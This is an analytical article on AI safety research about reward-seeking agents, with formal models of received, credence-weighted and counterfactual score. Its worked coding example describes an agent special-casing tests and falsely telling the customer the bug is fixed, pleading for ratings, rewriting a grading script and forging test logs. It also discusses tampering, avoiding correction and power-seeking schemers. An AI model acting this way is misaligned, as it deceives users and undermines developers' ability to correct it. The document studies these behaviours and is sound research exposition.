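# Counterfactual reward-seeking: AI agents that act for the score a grader would assign

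## Graders, scores and what a reward-seeking agent wants

A counterfactual reward-seeker is an AI agent that does whatever would earn it the highest score from the process that trains it, whether or not anything is scoring it at the time. The idea comes from AI safety research on what goals a model may pick up in training and how it will act on them afterwards. It concerns models trained by reinforcement learning, the method developers use to turn a language model (a predictor of text) into an agent that fixes software, searches the web or answers customers. A reward-seeking agent may do the same work as one that wants to help, but the two act differently when the highest-scoring action is not the most helpful one.

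### The training loop

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers adapting one of the company's models to their own tasks, describes a short cycle in which the model produces several answers to the same prompt and a grader gives each a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the parameters that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats across the whole set of prompts, and then the developer deploys the resulting model.

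The grader is whatever assigns the score. For code, it is often a set of test cases that the program must pass. It can also be a person, a reward model (a network that predicts what people would prefer), or an ordinary language model with a rubric. For example, OpenAI lets developers prompt a separate model to read each answer and return a number.

In the guide's worked example, a model fills in security questionnaires from a fictional company's policy document. Half the score comes from matching the right label (yes, no or needs review), and half from a second language model that rates the explanation between 0 and 1. One question is whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy doesn't mention it, so the right label is "needs review", and an answer that gives this label and explains the gap scores 1. An answer of yes that flatly asserts the company encrypts data in transit and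 at rest gets nothing for the label, but the rubric still gives its explanation 0.5, for a total of 0.25. An answer of yes with the remark that all data is protected by encryption totals 0.125, so a specific claim that the document doesn't support scores higher than a vague one.

A common form of the update measures each score against the average for the batch:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

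Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is one of the sampled answers, $R_i$ is its score, $\bar{R}$ is the average score, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. The update makes answers more likely if they score above the average and less likely if they score below it. If the batch held only the three earlier answers, the honest one would gain probability and the other two would lose it, with the vague one losing the most.

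Nothing in the formula refers to why the model answered as it did. OpenAI warns developers about a mundane version of this: they should make their tasks hard to guess, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and collect the score anyway. With models that reason in writing before they answer, the update strengthens the reasoning along with the answer. Whatever line of thought came before a high score becomes likelier, whether it was about encryption or about what the rubric rewards. (It does have to occur first. The method can't improve a model that never succeeds at a task, and by the same logic it can't reinforce a trick that the model never tries.)

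An episode is the stretch of actions that shares one score. For a coding agent, it may run from the user's request through dozens of file edits and test runs to the final message. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that an episode need not match a single transcript. If developers have a model do a job and then, for a separate score, confess to any cheating, the job and the confession are two episodes, even if they are in the same conversation. An episode can also span several transcripts that share one score.

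In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) says an episode ends at the point beyond which training doesn't penalise a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Developers can be wrong about where that point is, because calling something an episode doesn't determine how far ahead training pushes a model to look. Carlsmith describes an agent that can, each day, either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient training, the family that includes the formula above, produces agents that take the 1, so each day is an episode. In experiments he cites, Q-learning sometimes produced agents that gave the 10 to the next day's agent, even though the algorithm is designed to ignore rewards on later days.

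Most of this machinery stops after deployment. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, the company may train on a consumer's chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, if the session is flagged for safety review, or if the user rates it. Anthropic doesn't train on commercial customers' sessions unless they join a partner programme or send in feedback. There are exceptions, such as the coding agent described in Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*. Cursor turns live user interactions into reward signals and produces a new version of the model every five hours. So a deployed agent's session has some chance, often very small, of being used in training, and the session itself may contain little sign of whether it will be.

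### A behaviour and a motive

Developers rarely manage to write a grader that rewards exactly what they want. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way they did not intend. It is common, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists current models writing the expected test results directly into their code, training on the test set and playing down problems in their own work.

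Reward hacking is a behaviour, whereas reward-seeking is a motive: the agent chooses its actions because of what it believes the grader rewards. People often confuse the two because a reward-seeker with a sloppy grader will hack, but neither implies the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that always adds a "skip" marker to difficult tests. If training rewarded that often enough, the model may do it everywhere out of habit, without considering how anyone assigns the score. But a reward-seeker with a careful grader may never hack. On the encryption question it would answer "needs review" and explain the gap in the policy, as an honest agent would, because that answer earns full marks.

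One good or bad answer is therefore weak evidence of motive. The cases differ in how the agent responds when its beliefs about the grader change. If a reward-seeker is credibly told that the grader now prefers a confident yes, it answers yes. An agent with the skip-marker habit carries on as before, and an honest agent still reports the gap. Here, "wanting" a high score means little more than this pattern of dependence, and is not meant as a claim about a model's inner life. Højmark and colleagues build their measurements on this pattern. They expect some overlap in practice, since a model whose hacks are sophisticated and carry over to new kinds of task is more likely to be a reward-seeker than one with a single trick.

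An agent might want the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. Carlsmith compares the options to engineers at a widget company. One engineer just wants to make good widgets and gets good performance reviews as a by-product. Another aims at the reviews themselves. This engineer may simply like getting good reviews, which is a terminal motive, or may need them to get a raise and buy a nicer house, which is an instrumental one. Carlsmith calls an AI with the terminal motive a "reward-on-the-episode seeker". Such a system understands how its training works and values doing well by some part of the reward process for the current episode as an end in itself. This is the standard case in the literature.

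The phrase "some part of the reward process" is deliberately loose. An agent's conduct changes its weights through several steps: something collects data about what the agent did, something evaluates the data, the result is stored, and an algorithm uses it to update the weights. These steps nearly always agree during training, so training offers little basis for predicting which of them an agent would come to care about, and Carlsmith mostly treats them as one. Redwood Research likewise counts as reward-seekers both agents that want a high value in the literal reward variable and agents that want "the score the reward-model would assign". These two goals are equivalent during training. When nobody is training the agent, there may be no reward variable to raise, but the agent can still act for the score the reward model would assign.

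The behavior of an agent with the instrumental motive is less puzzling once training ends. Carlsmith uses a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in which developers reward a robot for going to one place but the robot's long-run goal is to be at another. The robot goes where the developers want as long as they might alter its goals, and goes where it wants once its weights are fixed. Predicting such an agent's behavior requires knowing its further goal and whether it still sees high scores as useful. High scores may remain useful after public release, since developers can keep training a model on its interactions with users. Carlsmith calls the agent a schemer if its further goal requires power for itself or for other AIs.

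A pure terminal seeker has no goal beyond the score. Real models may well have mixed motives, caring somewhat about the score, the user and other things, and the mixture matters a good deal once grading becomes unlikely.

### Where no score arrives

Redwood Research says people are often confused about what an agent that wants reward would do when no reward is given, and that the ambiguity is real. Reward was always available during training. An ordinary commercial session may have no grader, score or training update, and training doesn't determine how the agent's desire for the score extends to such a session.

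There are three main candidates:

- The agent tries to get graded, because only a score that something actually assigns will satisfy it. Call this a received-reward seeker.
- It falls back on its other motives, and does so more the surer it becomes that nothing is grading it. This is a credence-weighted seeker.
- It acts as if graded, choosing whatever would score highest if someone did compute a score, however unlikely that is. This is the counterfactual reward-seeker.

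Redwood Research distinguishes the last two using different names. Its "conditioning" seeker imagines the most likely way it could still be in training and acts on that "no matter how much evidence suggests otherwise", while its "non-conditioning" seeker gives the score less weight as training comes to look less likely. These three candidates may not be the only ones. Redwood Research also raises the possibility that seeking reward might stop making sense to a deployed agent, which would then reflect on what to do instead and reach a conclusion that is hard to predict.

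A small case makes the differences easier to follow. A coding agent is working for a paying customer, and almost certainly nobody will ever score the session. The customer has asked it to fix a bug that makes several tests fail. The agent has looked at the code and isn't sure it can find the cause. It can do one of four things:

- (A) Report honestly that it is stuck, and describe what it has tried.
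- (B) Attempt a real fix, which may fail.
- (C) Special-case the tests: add code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, then tell the customer that the bug is gone.
- (D) Do something odd that makes the developers likely to add the episode to their training data.

A conscientious programmer would choose between options A and B. Which is better depends on how likely the fix is to work and how much a failed attempt would harm the customer. Option C is a familiar kind of reward hacking. It leaves the customer worse off than A does, with a broken program and a false belief about it.

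Option D is less obvious. The agent might fill its final message with pleas for a thumbs-up, because user feedback is one way that even a commercial session can reach Anthropic's training data. A grader who read that message would presumably mark it down, but the pleas would make it more likely that a grader read it at all. A received-reward seeker might accept a lower score in exchange for that better chance.

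The credence-weighted seeker has no such reason to choose D. It is confident that nothing is grading it, so it gives the score little weight, and its choice depends on what else it cares about. It picks A if it leans towards honesty, but might still pick C if it strongly dislikes leaving tests failing. The counterfactual reward-seeker also rejects D, because a better chance of being graded doesn't raise the score its conduct would get if graded, and the pleading would lower that score. Its choice among A, B and C depends on the grader it has in mind. If that grader only runs the tests, C is the safest way to a high score. If the grader also reads the code and penalises special-casing, the agent may attempt the fix or admit that it is stuck.

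## The objective stated precisely: received, credence-weighted and counterfactual score

In the coding example, the three kinds of reward-seeker differ in how much it matters to them that nobody will grade the session. To state this difference exactly, let $a$ be the agent's conduct in an episode, $T$ the event that the episode is graded, and $R$ the score.

A received-reward seeker maximises the score it can actually expect to get:

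$$V_{\text{received}}(a) = P(T\mid a)\;\mathbb{E}[R\mid T,a]$$

The first factor is the chance that an episode is graded given that conduct, and the second is the average score when it is graded. An ungraded episode adds nothing, so the agent can gain either by scoring higher or by making grading more likely.

A credence-weighted seeker maximises a mixture:

$$V_{\text{credence}}(a) = p\,S(a) + (1-p)\,M(a)$$

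Here $p$ is the agent's confidence that the episode is graded, based on what it has seen before it acts. $S(a)$ is the score that conduct $a$ would get, and $M(a)$ measures how well $a$ serves everything else the agent cares about.

A counterfactual reward-seeker maximises the expected score if grading were imposed:

$$V_{\text{counterfactual}}(a) = \mathbb{E}[R\mid do(T),\,a]$$

The $do$ notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Here it means that someone steps in and grades the episode, whatever would otherwise have happened. The formula doesn't include the chance of grading, so the agent chooses the same way whether that chance is one in two or one in a billion.

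### Four options and a two per cent chance

In the earlier example, the agent can't find the bug. Suppose the grader scores the work mainly by running the tests, with some credit for a clear report. Suppose also that an ordinary session has a 2% chance of being graded, and that the chance rises to 50% if the agent pleads for a rating.

| Option | Score if graded | Chance of grading | Received reward | Received reward, all scores lowered by 1 |
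|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: report being stuck | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | −0.014 |
| B: attempt a real fix | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | −0.008 |
| C: special-case the tests | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | −0.002 |
| D: plead for a rating | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.200 | −0.300 |

The received-reward seeker picks D, which is worth more than ten times as much to it as C. The counterfactual seeker looks only at the scores and picks C. Without D, both agents would pick C, because A, B and C have the same chance of being graded, and multiplying their scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. So the two objectives lead to different choices only when the choice affects the odds of grading, or when those odds are exactly zero and the received-reward seeker is indifferent between the options.

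The last column shows what happens if the developers subtract 1 from every score, so that a perfect session earns 0 and a worthless one earns −1. The received-reward seeker now prefers C. The chance of being graded still affects its choice, but it now favors avoiding grading. Suppose it could also delete its logs so that the session almost certainly never reaches the training data, with a 0.001 chance of grading and a score of 0.1 before the subtraction. This option would be worth 0.0001 without the subtraction, less than any other, but −0.0009 with it, which is better than C.

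The counterfactual seeker's choice can't change, because lowering every score by 1 leaves the highest one highest. Nor does the subtraction change training. The update described earlier compares each score with the batch average, and the constant cancels:

$$(R_i - 1) - (\bar{R} - 1) = R_i - \bar{R}$$

Two developers could therefore run identical training, one with scores from 0 to 1 and the other with scores from −1 to 0, and the agent would learn nothing from the updates about how an ungraded session compares with a graded one. The formula for received reward counts an ungraded session as a score of 0. If such a session is instead worth $u$ to the agent, the agent prefers D to C only when $u$ is below about 0.38. "It wants to receive reward" is therefore a much less definite prediction than it sounds, since it covers both agents that seek grading and agents that avoid it.

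### When the score competes with other motives

For the credence-weighted seeker, suppose the other motive is doing what the developers and the customer intend, which values A at 0.5, B at 0.6 and C at −0.5. Option B happens to be worth 0.6 by both standards, so its total is 0.6 at any level of confidence. Option C is worth

$$0.9p - 0.5(1-p) = 1.4p - 0.5$$

which overtakes 0.6 at $p = 1.1/1.4$, or about 0.79. Below that the agent attempts the fix, and above it the agent special-cases the tests. (Option A never wins, because B beats it on both counts. The same goes for D if pleading serves the customer no better than B does.) At the 2% of an ordinary session, C is worth −0.472 and the agent behaves well by a wide margin.

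The margin depends on how strongly the agent cares about the score. If it cares $w$ times as much about the score as about its other motive, the first term becomes $w\,p\,S(a)$ and the agent switches at a lower $p$. With $w$ at about 180, it special-cases the tests even when $p$ is 2%. An observer who saw only sessions like this one couldn't tell this agent from a counterfactual seeker. The two would behave differently at a much lower $p$. At one in a million, this agent would need a $w$ of nearly four million to still special-case the tests.

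Without the other motive, the agent's objective is just $p\,S(a)$, so it picks C for any fixed $p$ above zero, however small. A credence-weighted seeker that cares only about the score therefore acts exactly like a counterfactual one until it becomes certain that nobody is grading.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove a general form of this result. They compare two gamblers, one convinced that a coin will land tails and the other aware of the true odds but due the same payoff whatever happens if it lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds. The theorem covers any event that is "unriggable", meaning that the agent's policy can't affect its probability. An agent that acts as if such an event were impossible behaves the same way as one with accurate beliefs that gets a constant payoff $c$ whenever the event occurs. Applied to grading,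 the second agent maximises

$$P(T)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid T,a] + (1-P(T))\,c$$

and since $P(T)$ doesn't depend on $a$, only the expected score can affect the ranking. An agent that special-cases tests in an obviously ungraded session therefore need not be confused about where it is. It may know perfectly well that nobody is grading, and have no preference about what happens when nobody is.

Acting as if always graded can be desirable, and Armstrong and O'Rourke propose it as a safety technique. In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Humans check the age of only 1% of attendees. If the robot is rewarded for both jobs, it does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns an expected reward of 0.99 per attendee, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by appearance. If it acts as though a human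 always checks, it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. This works because the imagined human looks at identity documents and catches every mistake, whereas the coding agent's imagined grader mostly runs tests, which can miss mistakes.

The robot also shows why $p$ has to be fixed before the agent acts. Its drinks reward has the same form as the credence-weighted objective, with one value if the customer has a wristband and another if not. Since the robot hands out the wristbands, it can bring about whichever case gives the higher reward. A credence-weighted agent that could raise its own chance of being graded would have a similar incentive. Suppose it could special-case the tests and add a plea that raised the chance to 95% but lowered its score slightly, to 0.85. The agent would value this at about 0.78, more than the honest fix, because the higher chance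 of grading would give the score more weight relative to its scruples. One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedies is to base the reward on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had followed a default policy of always checking documents. The analogous remedy here would fix $p$ at whatever it would be if the agent simply did the job.

### What "reward" means when nobody is training

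These formulas assume that an ungraded episode would have received a particular score if it had been graded. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the Alignment Forum, Ngo doubted that this makes much sense. He was responding to an essay by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Cohen and colleagues, which both focused on models that learn the goal of getting high reward. He wrote that reward "doesn't apply outside training", and that even inside training it depends on the algorithm. A deployed model that took the goal of high reward literally would mainly try to persuade its developers to add the session to the training data. This is option D, and Ngo thought people would notice it. He also wondered whether negative rewards would prevent the problem, and remarked that the zero point is arbitrary.

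Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that if developers train on random samples of deployed sessions, reward still has a meaning after deployment: the reward a session would get if it were sampled. He saw several plausible ways to extend the idea to sessions that obviously won't be sampled. An agent might care about the physical machinery that produces rewards, the selection that the training algorithm carries out, what follows if it conditions on an unlikely event, or a causal counterfactual. He thought nearly all of them led to the same result. Cotra agreed that the idea was natural enough and said she could easily imagine being an AI system and asking, "How much reward would this episode get if it were sampled for training?"

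Alex Turner, a critic of the reward-seeking hypothesis, raised a harder case. An AI copies itself to a distant server, and then an explosion destroys the original lab and the register that held the AI's reward. Turner asked what it would mean for that episode to have been sampled. Christiano accepted that the answer is ambiguous there, but said his claim was about the typical deployed session, where one can ask what would have happened if the random draw that selects training data had come out differently. That seems right for the coding agent. Its session is ordinary and a grader for such sessions exists, so the question of what it would have scored has a clear meaning, though this doesn't settle whether training would make a model care about the answer.

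The readings may all lead an AI to seize power, but they easily lead to different behavior in less dramatic cases, as C and D already show. The shared outcome Christiano had in mind was an AI taking power to secure its reward. Ngo countered with versions of the goal that he thought would lead to other outcomes. An agent that wanted to impress its critic, the component that estimates reward in some training methods, might rewrite the critic to give high marks and then stop. An agent that wanted to avoid low rewards on the particular computers used in training might destroy those computers and stop. Christiano answered that each of these still involves grabbing power and doing something bad in deployment, even if the agent does not want to keep the power.

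### Conditioning on grading and imposing it

Christiano preferred to say that an agent should maximise reward *conditioned on* the episode appearing in training. Ngo saw a difficulty with this, because the agent's actions can affect whether the episode appears in training. If someone credibly tells such an agent that its data won't be used unless it misbehaves badly, then on Ngo's reading it will misbehave just enough for the data to be used. It would act as if getting into the training data were a goal in itself, which Christiano had said it wouldn't do.

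A version of the coding case shows what goes wrong. Say the company grades a session only if a monitor detects special-casing. Options A and B then have no chance of being graded. The conditional expectation is a ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid T,a] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\cdot 1_T\mid a]}{P(T\mid a)}$$

where $1_T$ equals 1 if the episode is graded and 0 if it isn't. For A and B both the top and the bottom are zero, so the expression is undefined. Only C has a value, and an agent that could choose only among options with values would choose C, even if the grader gave it almost nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula for disbelieving an event has the same limit, since it divides by the probability that the event doesn't happen.

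Imposing grading avoids this. $\mathbb{E}[R\mid do(T),a]$ is the score the grader would be expected to give option $a$ if someone put the session in front of it, regardless of the monitor. Both A and B have such a score, and B's is higher if the grader marks down the special-casing that the monitor catches. Christiano made much the same point in his reply to Ngo. If a model misbehaves to get its data used, he argued, the misbehaviour earns a low reward and training selects against it, so the model learns not to sacrifice reward for a better chance of being trained on. He conceded that the resulting behaviour is hard to summarise in an English sentence, but the $do$ formula summarises it fairly well.

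Conditioning can also mislead when every option has some chance of being graded. Suppose B scores 0.6 on average because the fix works 60% of the time, earning 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Suppose too that grading depends on customer ratings, and that customers rate 4% of successful fixes and 1% of failures. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid T,B] = \frac{0.6\times 0.04}{0.6\times 0.04 + 0.4\times 0.01} \approx 0.86$$

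If the customers are instead complainers, who rate 1% of successes and 4% of failures, the same calculation gives about 0.27, which is below the 0.3 for admitting defeat. The fix and the grader are the same in both cases, but grading now provides different evidence about whether the fix worked. With grading imposed, B is worth 0.6 in both cases.

The two approaches agree when the developers pick sessions purely at random, because a random draw gives no information about the conduct or its outcome. This was Christiano's starting case, which explains why he could move between the two so easily. Real selection is rarely purely random, since it tends to rely on user ratings and safety flags, which depend on what happened in the session.

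Conditioning on being in training and imposing grading also differ in what the agent imagines about its surroundings. If the coding agent conditions on being in training, as Redwood Research thinks a deployed reward-seeker may, it should also infer that the customer is probably simulated and the repository built for the exercise. If it imposes grading instead, the customer stays real and a grader is added. The agent can also imagine a different grader in each case, such as a script that runs the tests in a training environment in the first and perhaps a person reading a flagged transcript in the second.

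### Which grader the agent has in mind

Suppose the agent is unsure whether the imagined grader only runs the tests or also reads the code. Special-casing the tests (C) scores 0.9 if the grader only runs them and 0.1 if it also reads the code, while the real fix (B) scores 0.6 either way. If $q$ is the probability that the grader reads the code, C has an expected score of $0.9 - 0.8q$, and the agent switches to B once $q$ exceeds 0.375. The agent is a counterfactual reward-seeker whether $q$ is above or below that threshold.

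Even with a single grader, "the score it would give" can mean either the current scoring function's output for what the agent did, or the number the physical scoring process would produce if it ran after anything the agent had done to it. The two match unless the agent can interfere with the process.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) works out when an agent benefits from interfering with its reward. Its running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. One tile sets the reward for each rock in the goal area and another sets the reward for each diamond. Each setting flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. The settings start out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalizing diamonds, but they change to the intended values if the agent walks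 over a tile that represents the user.

An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both values to +1 and collect everything. An agent of a different design evaluates its plans by the function in force when it makes them. Write $S_t$ for the state of the grid at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ for the settings at that time, and $\Theta_k$ for the settings in force at the moment of choice, $k$. The change of objective is then

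$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The sum on the left is the physical reading, and the sum on the right is the fixed-function reading, in which altering later settings no longer directly increases the total.

We can carry this over to the coding agent by adding two options. In F, the agent rewrites the grading script to return full marks for anything. In G, it leaves the script alone and forges the test log that the script reads. Neither option fixes the bug, so we assume that the original grader would give 0 if it were given the true state of the program.

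| What "the score" means | B: real fix | C: special-case the tests | F: rewrite the script | G: forge the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the physical process, if run | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Current function, applied to the evidence it would see | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Current function, applied to what the agent believes is true | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward function is held fixed, the agent gains nothing from F but can still gain from G. Everitt and colleagues treat forging the evidence as a separate problem, and illustrate it with an agent that sticks pictures of diamonds over its own camera lens. The function still works as designed, but it counts the pictures as diamonds. They discuss one remedy, proposed by Bill Hibbard, that computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. This works only if the reward function can interpret those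 beliefs accurately.

C rewards special-casing in every row, because the tests do pass and the grader does reward passing tests. Special-casing exploits a badly chosen reward function without tampering with it, and Everitt and colleagues say that preventing tampering leaves open how to specify a good reward function. Even the most restrained counterfactual reward-seeker would still leave the customer with a broken program.

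In a customer's session, G is a more realistic worry than F. The script that would grade the session, if there is one, is probably on the developer's machines, out of the agent's reach, but the agent writes the log and the final message itself. Where an agent can reach the training system, the stage of the reward process it cares about also starts to matter. Redwood Research describes an agent that seeks the number used for the weight update. If it found a bug that let it overwrite that number, it would do so, even if the tests failed and the log showed a low reward. An agent that cared about the logged number would have no reason to exploit that bug.

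Under the fixed-function reading, an agent has no reason to tamper, but it may have a reason to protect a mistaken function from correction. In the grid, an agent that plans by its current settings, and foresees that new settings would change its later choices, avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that the reason to avoid the user disappears if the agent plans as though its current settings will govern all its future actions. That agent doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The result assumes that the settings affect the world only through the agent's choices, and that reward depends on the state of the world and not on the settings themselves.

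On a third reading, between the fixed function and the physical process, the grader is what it would have become if the agent had left it alone. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that optimise the reward function that would have resulted from a harmless default policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. In the grid, such an agent works out that the user would have corrected the settings, so it gathers diamonds. A coding agent with this view of its grader would gain nothing from rewriting the script, but would take account of repairs the developers were going to make anyway. If it expected them to start penalising special-casing before they graded the session, it would switch from C to B while the old script was still in place.

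## Why training could produce an agent that acts as if always graded

Training changes a model only through graded episodes. If an agent special-cases the tests in an ungraded session, no update corrects or reinforces that behavior. So a model that acts as if it were always graded must have learned to do so in graded episodes and kept doing it in ungraded ones. The arguments for expecting this concern what an agent learns in graded episodes about the temptations to give up score in order to be graded and to ease off when nobody seems to be grading.

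### Giving up score to get graded

Take a model that faces the four options in the coding example and has one adjustable weight $\theta_a$ for each, with the probability $\pi(a)$ of an option proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$. Its sessions produce an update only when something grades them. Each update is proportional to the score minus a baseline $b$, as in the training formula given earlier. Averaged over many sessions, the weight for option $a$ then moves by

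$$\Delta\theta_a \;\propto\; \pi(a)\Big[P(T\mid a)\,(R(a)-b)\;-\;K\Big],\qquad K=\sum_{a'}\pi(a')\,P(T\mid a')\,(R(a')-b)$$

where $R(a)$ is the average score of option $a$. If $b$ is the mean score of the graded episodes, $K$ is zero, which leaves

$$\Delta\theta_a \;\propto\; \pi(a)\,P(T\mid a)\,(R(a)-b)$$

Training makes an option more likely if it scores above the graded average and less likely if it scores below. The chance of grading affects how fast this happens, but not the direction.

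If the model starts out equally likely to choose each option, the mean graded score is 0.42. This is close to D's score because D accounts for most of the graded sessions.

| Option | Score | Chance of grading | Push with $b=0.42$ | Push with no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: report being stuck | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.0006 | −0.013 |
| B: attempt a real fix | 0.6 | 0.02 | +0.0009 | −0.012 |
| C: special-case the tests | 0.9 | 0.02 | +0.0024 | −0.010 |
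| D: plead for a rating | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.0027 | +0.035 |

With the baseline, C gains the most and D loses the most. Without it, only D gains, because every graded session with a positive score strengthens whatever the model did in it, and pleading gets graded 25 times as often as anything else. In this case $K$ is the average received reward, so training favors the option a received-reward seeker would choose. Like that seeker's objective, the method also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If scores ran from −1 to 0, it would push the model away from being graded.

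Textbooks usually present the baseline as a way to reduce noise that leaves the average direction of the update alone. That is true when every episode gets a score. When conduct affects the odds of grading, the average update instead follows the gradient of

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,P(T\mid a)\,R(a)\;-\;b\sum_a \pi(a)\,P(T\mid a)$$

with $b$ held fixed. This is received reward minus a charge of $b$ for each graded session, which amounts to treating an ungraded session as worth $b$. The earlier threshold of about 0.38 for that value therefore applies to $b$ as well: if the two options start out equally likely, training pushes harder towards D than towards C only while $b$ is below it.

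In his exchange with Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano claimed that training selects against sacrificing reward for a better chance of being trained on. That claim depends on the baseline, and even with one, it describes where training ends up better than it describes each step. If a model reports being stuck 97% of the time and picks each of the other options 1% of the time, its mean graded score is about 0.33. Pleading (D) scores higher than that, and training reinforces it about three times as strongly as C because it is graded much more often. Pleading therefore spreads first. Training starts to select against it only once the average score passes 0.4, so a run that stopped before then could leave a model that begs for ratings.

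In most training, the model can't influence whether it is graded. In GRPO, a common method that compares each answer with a group of others to the same prompt, every answer gets a score, so D is a poor answer that scores 0.4 and loses with or without a baseline. Received reward and counterfactual score therefore rank the options identically, and training can't favor one objective over the other. The pressure Christiano described arises only where the model's behavior affects selection, as in Cursor's training on live sessions.

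Comparing answers within a group also has the side effect that an answer benefits if the others do badly. Redwood Research points out that a model that found a way to sabotage the other answers would be reinforced for it.

### Easing off when nobody seems to be grading

Training could select against the credence-weighted seeker because some training environments look like real work. Suppose the coding agent wrongly concludes in one of them that it is almost certainly serving a customer, and so follows its scruples. It attempts the real fix and scores 0.6. An agent that always assumes it is in training special-cases the tests and scores 0.9, so the update favors that assumption. Redwood Research gives this as a theoretical reason to expect reward-seekers to condition on being in training, since one that doesn't might "slack off" by mistake.

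An agent that wrongly believes it is being graded loses no score, because none is being assigned. Training therefore penalises only the opposite mistake, which is to believe it is not being graded when it is.

If the agent makes the mistake in 0.1% of training episodes and loses 0.3 reward each time, on a scale from 0 to 1, its average loss is 0.0003 per episode. A run of a million episodes would contain a thousand such mistakes, each losing the full 0.3, so training could still correct the habit if it depended on weights that affected little else. But if the same weights also matter in ordinary episodes, almost any other effect they have on reward would outweigh an average loss of 0.0003.

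The pressure can also vanish entirely. Redwood Research concedes that it may be weak if a model is never as confident during training that it is deployed as it will be in actual deployment. The earlier numbers show why. A credence-weighted agent that cares $w$ times as much about the score as about its other motive special-cases the tests when

$$w \;>\; \frac{1.1}{0.3}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is its confidence that the session is graded. Say $p$ never falls below 5% in training. An agent with $w=70$ then special-cases the tests in every training episode and earns the same scores as a counterfactual reward-seeker. In a customer's session, with $p$ at 2%, it would need a $w$ of about 180 to do the same, so it attempts the real fix. No update has ever distinguished the two agents.

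The pressure to act as if always graded depends on how well models can tell training from deployment. A model that always knows the difference never mistakes training for deployment, so it has no such mistakes to learn from. Developers who build very realistic training environments, perhaps so that models can't recognise them, may also teach the models to ignore signs that nobody is grading.

### Other motives that score just as well

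Both arguments assume an agent that already cares about the score, and training might never produce one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that preceded *Fitness-Seekers*, gives a general way to think about which motives training produces. It treats a model's decisions as the result of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. A motive is a pattern that favors actions predicted to bring about a particular outcome.

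The essay's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's rating. Its actions affect the tests and the rating, which determine the reward. Reward determines how much influence the responsible patterns have on the deployed model, and that influence has further effects on the world. Three families of motive do as well as possible under this arrangement:

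- Reward-seekers aim at the reward, or at something very close to it in the causal chain. One close relative aims directly at having influence in deployment.
- Schemers aim at something further along, such as long-term power, and need influence in deployment to get it.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives that together produce the highest-scoring behavior. One might combine a wish to make tests pass, a taste for code that reward models like, and a habit of special-casing any test that looks wrong.

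Whenever the grader is flawed, this list leaves out the motive the developers intended. An agent that does what the customer wants picks B and scores 0.6, while members of all three families can score 0.9.

Reward-seekers, schemers and kludges can all score well in training, so other factors must determine which one training produces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls these factors implicit priors. Simplicity favors reward-seekers and schemers, because a single goal can produce good scores everywhere and might take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of drives. Speed favors kludges, because a habit runs faster than reasoning about a grader. It also favors reward-seekers over schemers, who need an extra step to work out why a high score serves their real goal. A schemer may gradually lose that step and turn into a reward-seeker if scheming never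 calls for anything but a high score during training, because the circuitry for doing something else goes unused. The number of possible goals favors schemers over reward-seekers, because many long-term goals would lead to scheming and only a few goals count as reward-seeking.

A kludge of separate drives works poorly on new kinds of task. When a model has no ready-made drive for a task but knows what would score well, training strengthens whatever general motive uses that knowledge. The essay compares this to the way language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising passages. But developers may use only a few different graders, and then one drive per grader could be enough. The essay also cites a model that Anthropic researchers trained, which cared about reward hacking when coding but behaved well in chat.

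Training can only select among behaviours the model tries, so the starting point also matters. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish training without discovering hacks that would have earned reward. A model penalised early for a crude hack might never try a subtler version that would succeed. With more training, the model is more likely to find such hacks. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, tentatively suggests that if over 90% of training compute went to reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model would exploit most errors in the reward, which would make reward-seeking more likely.

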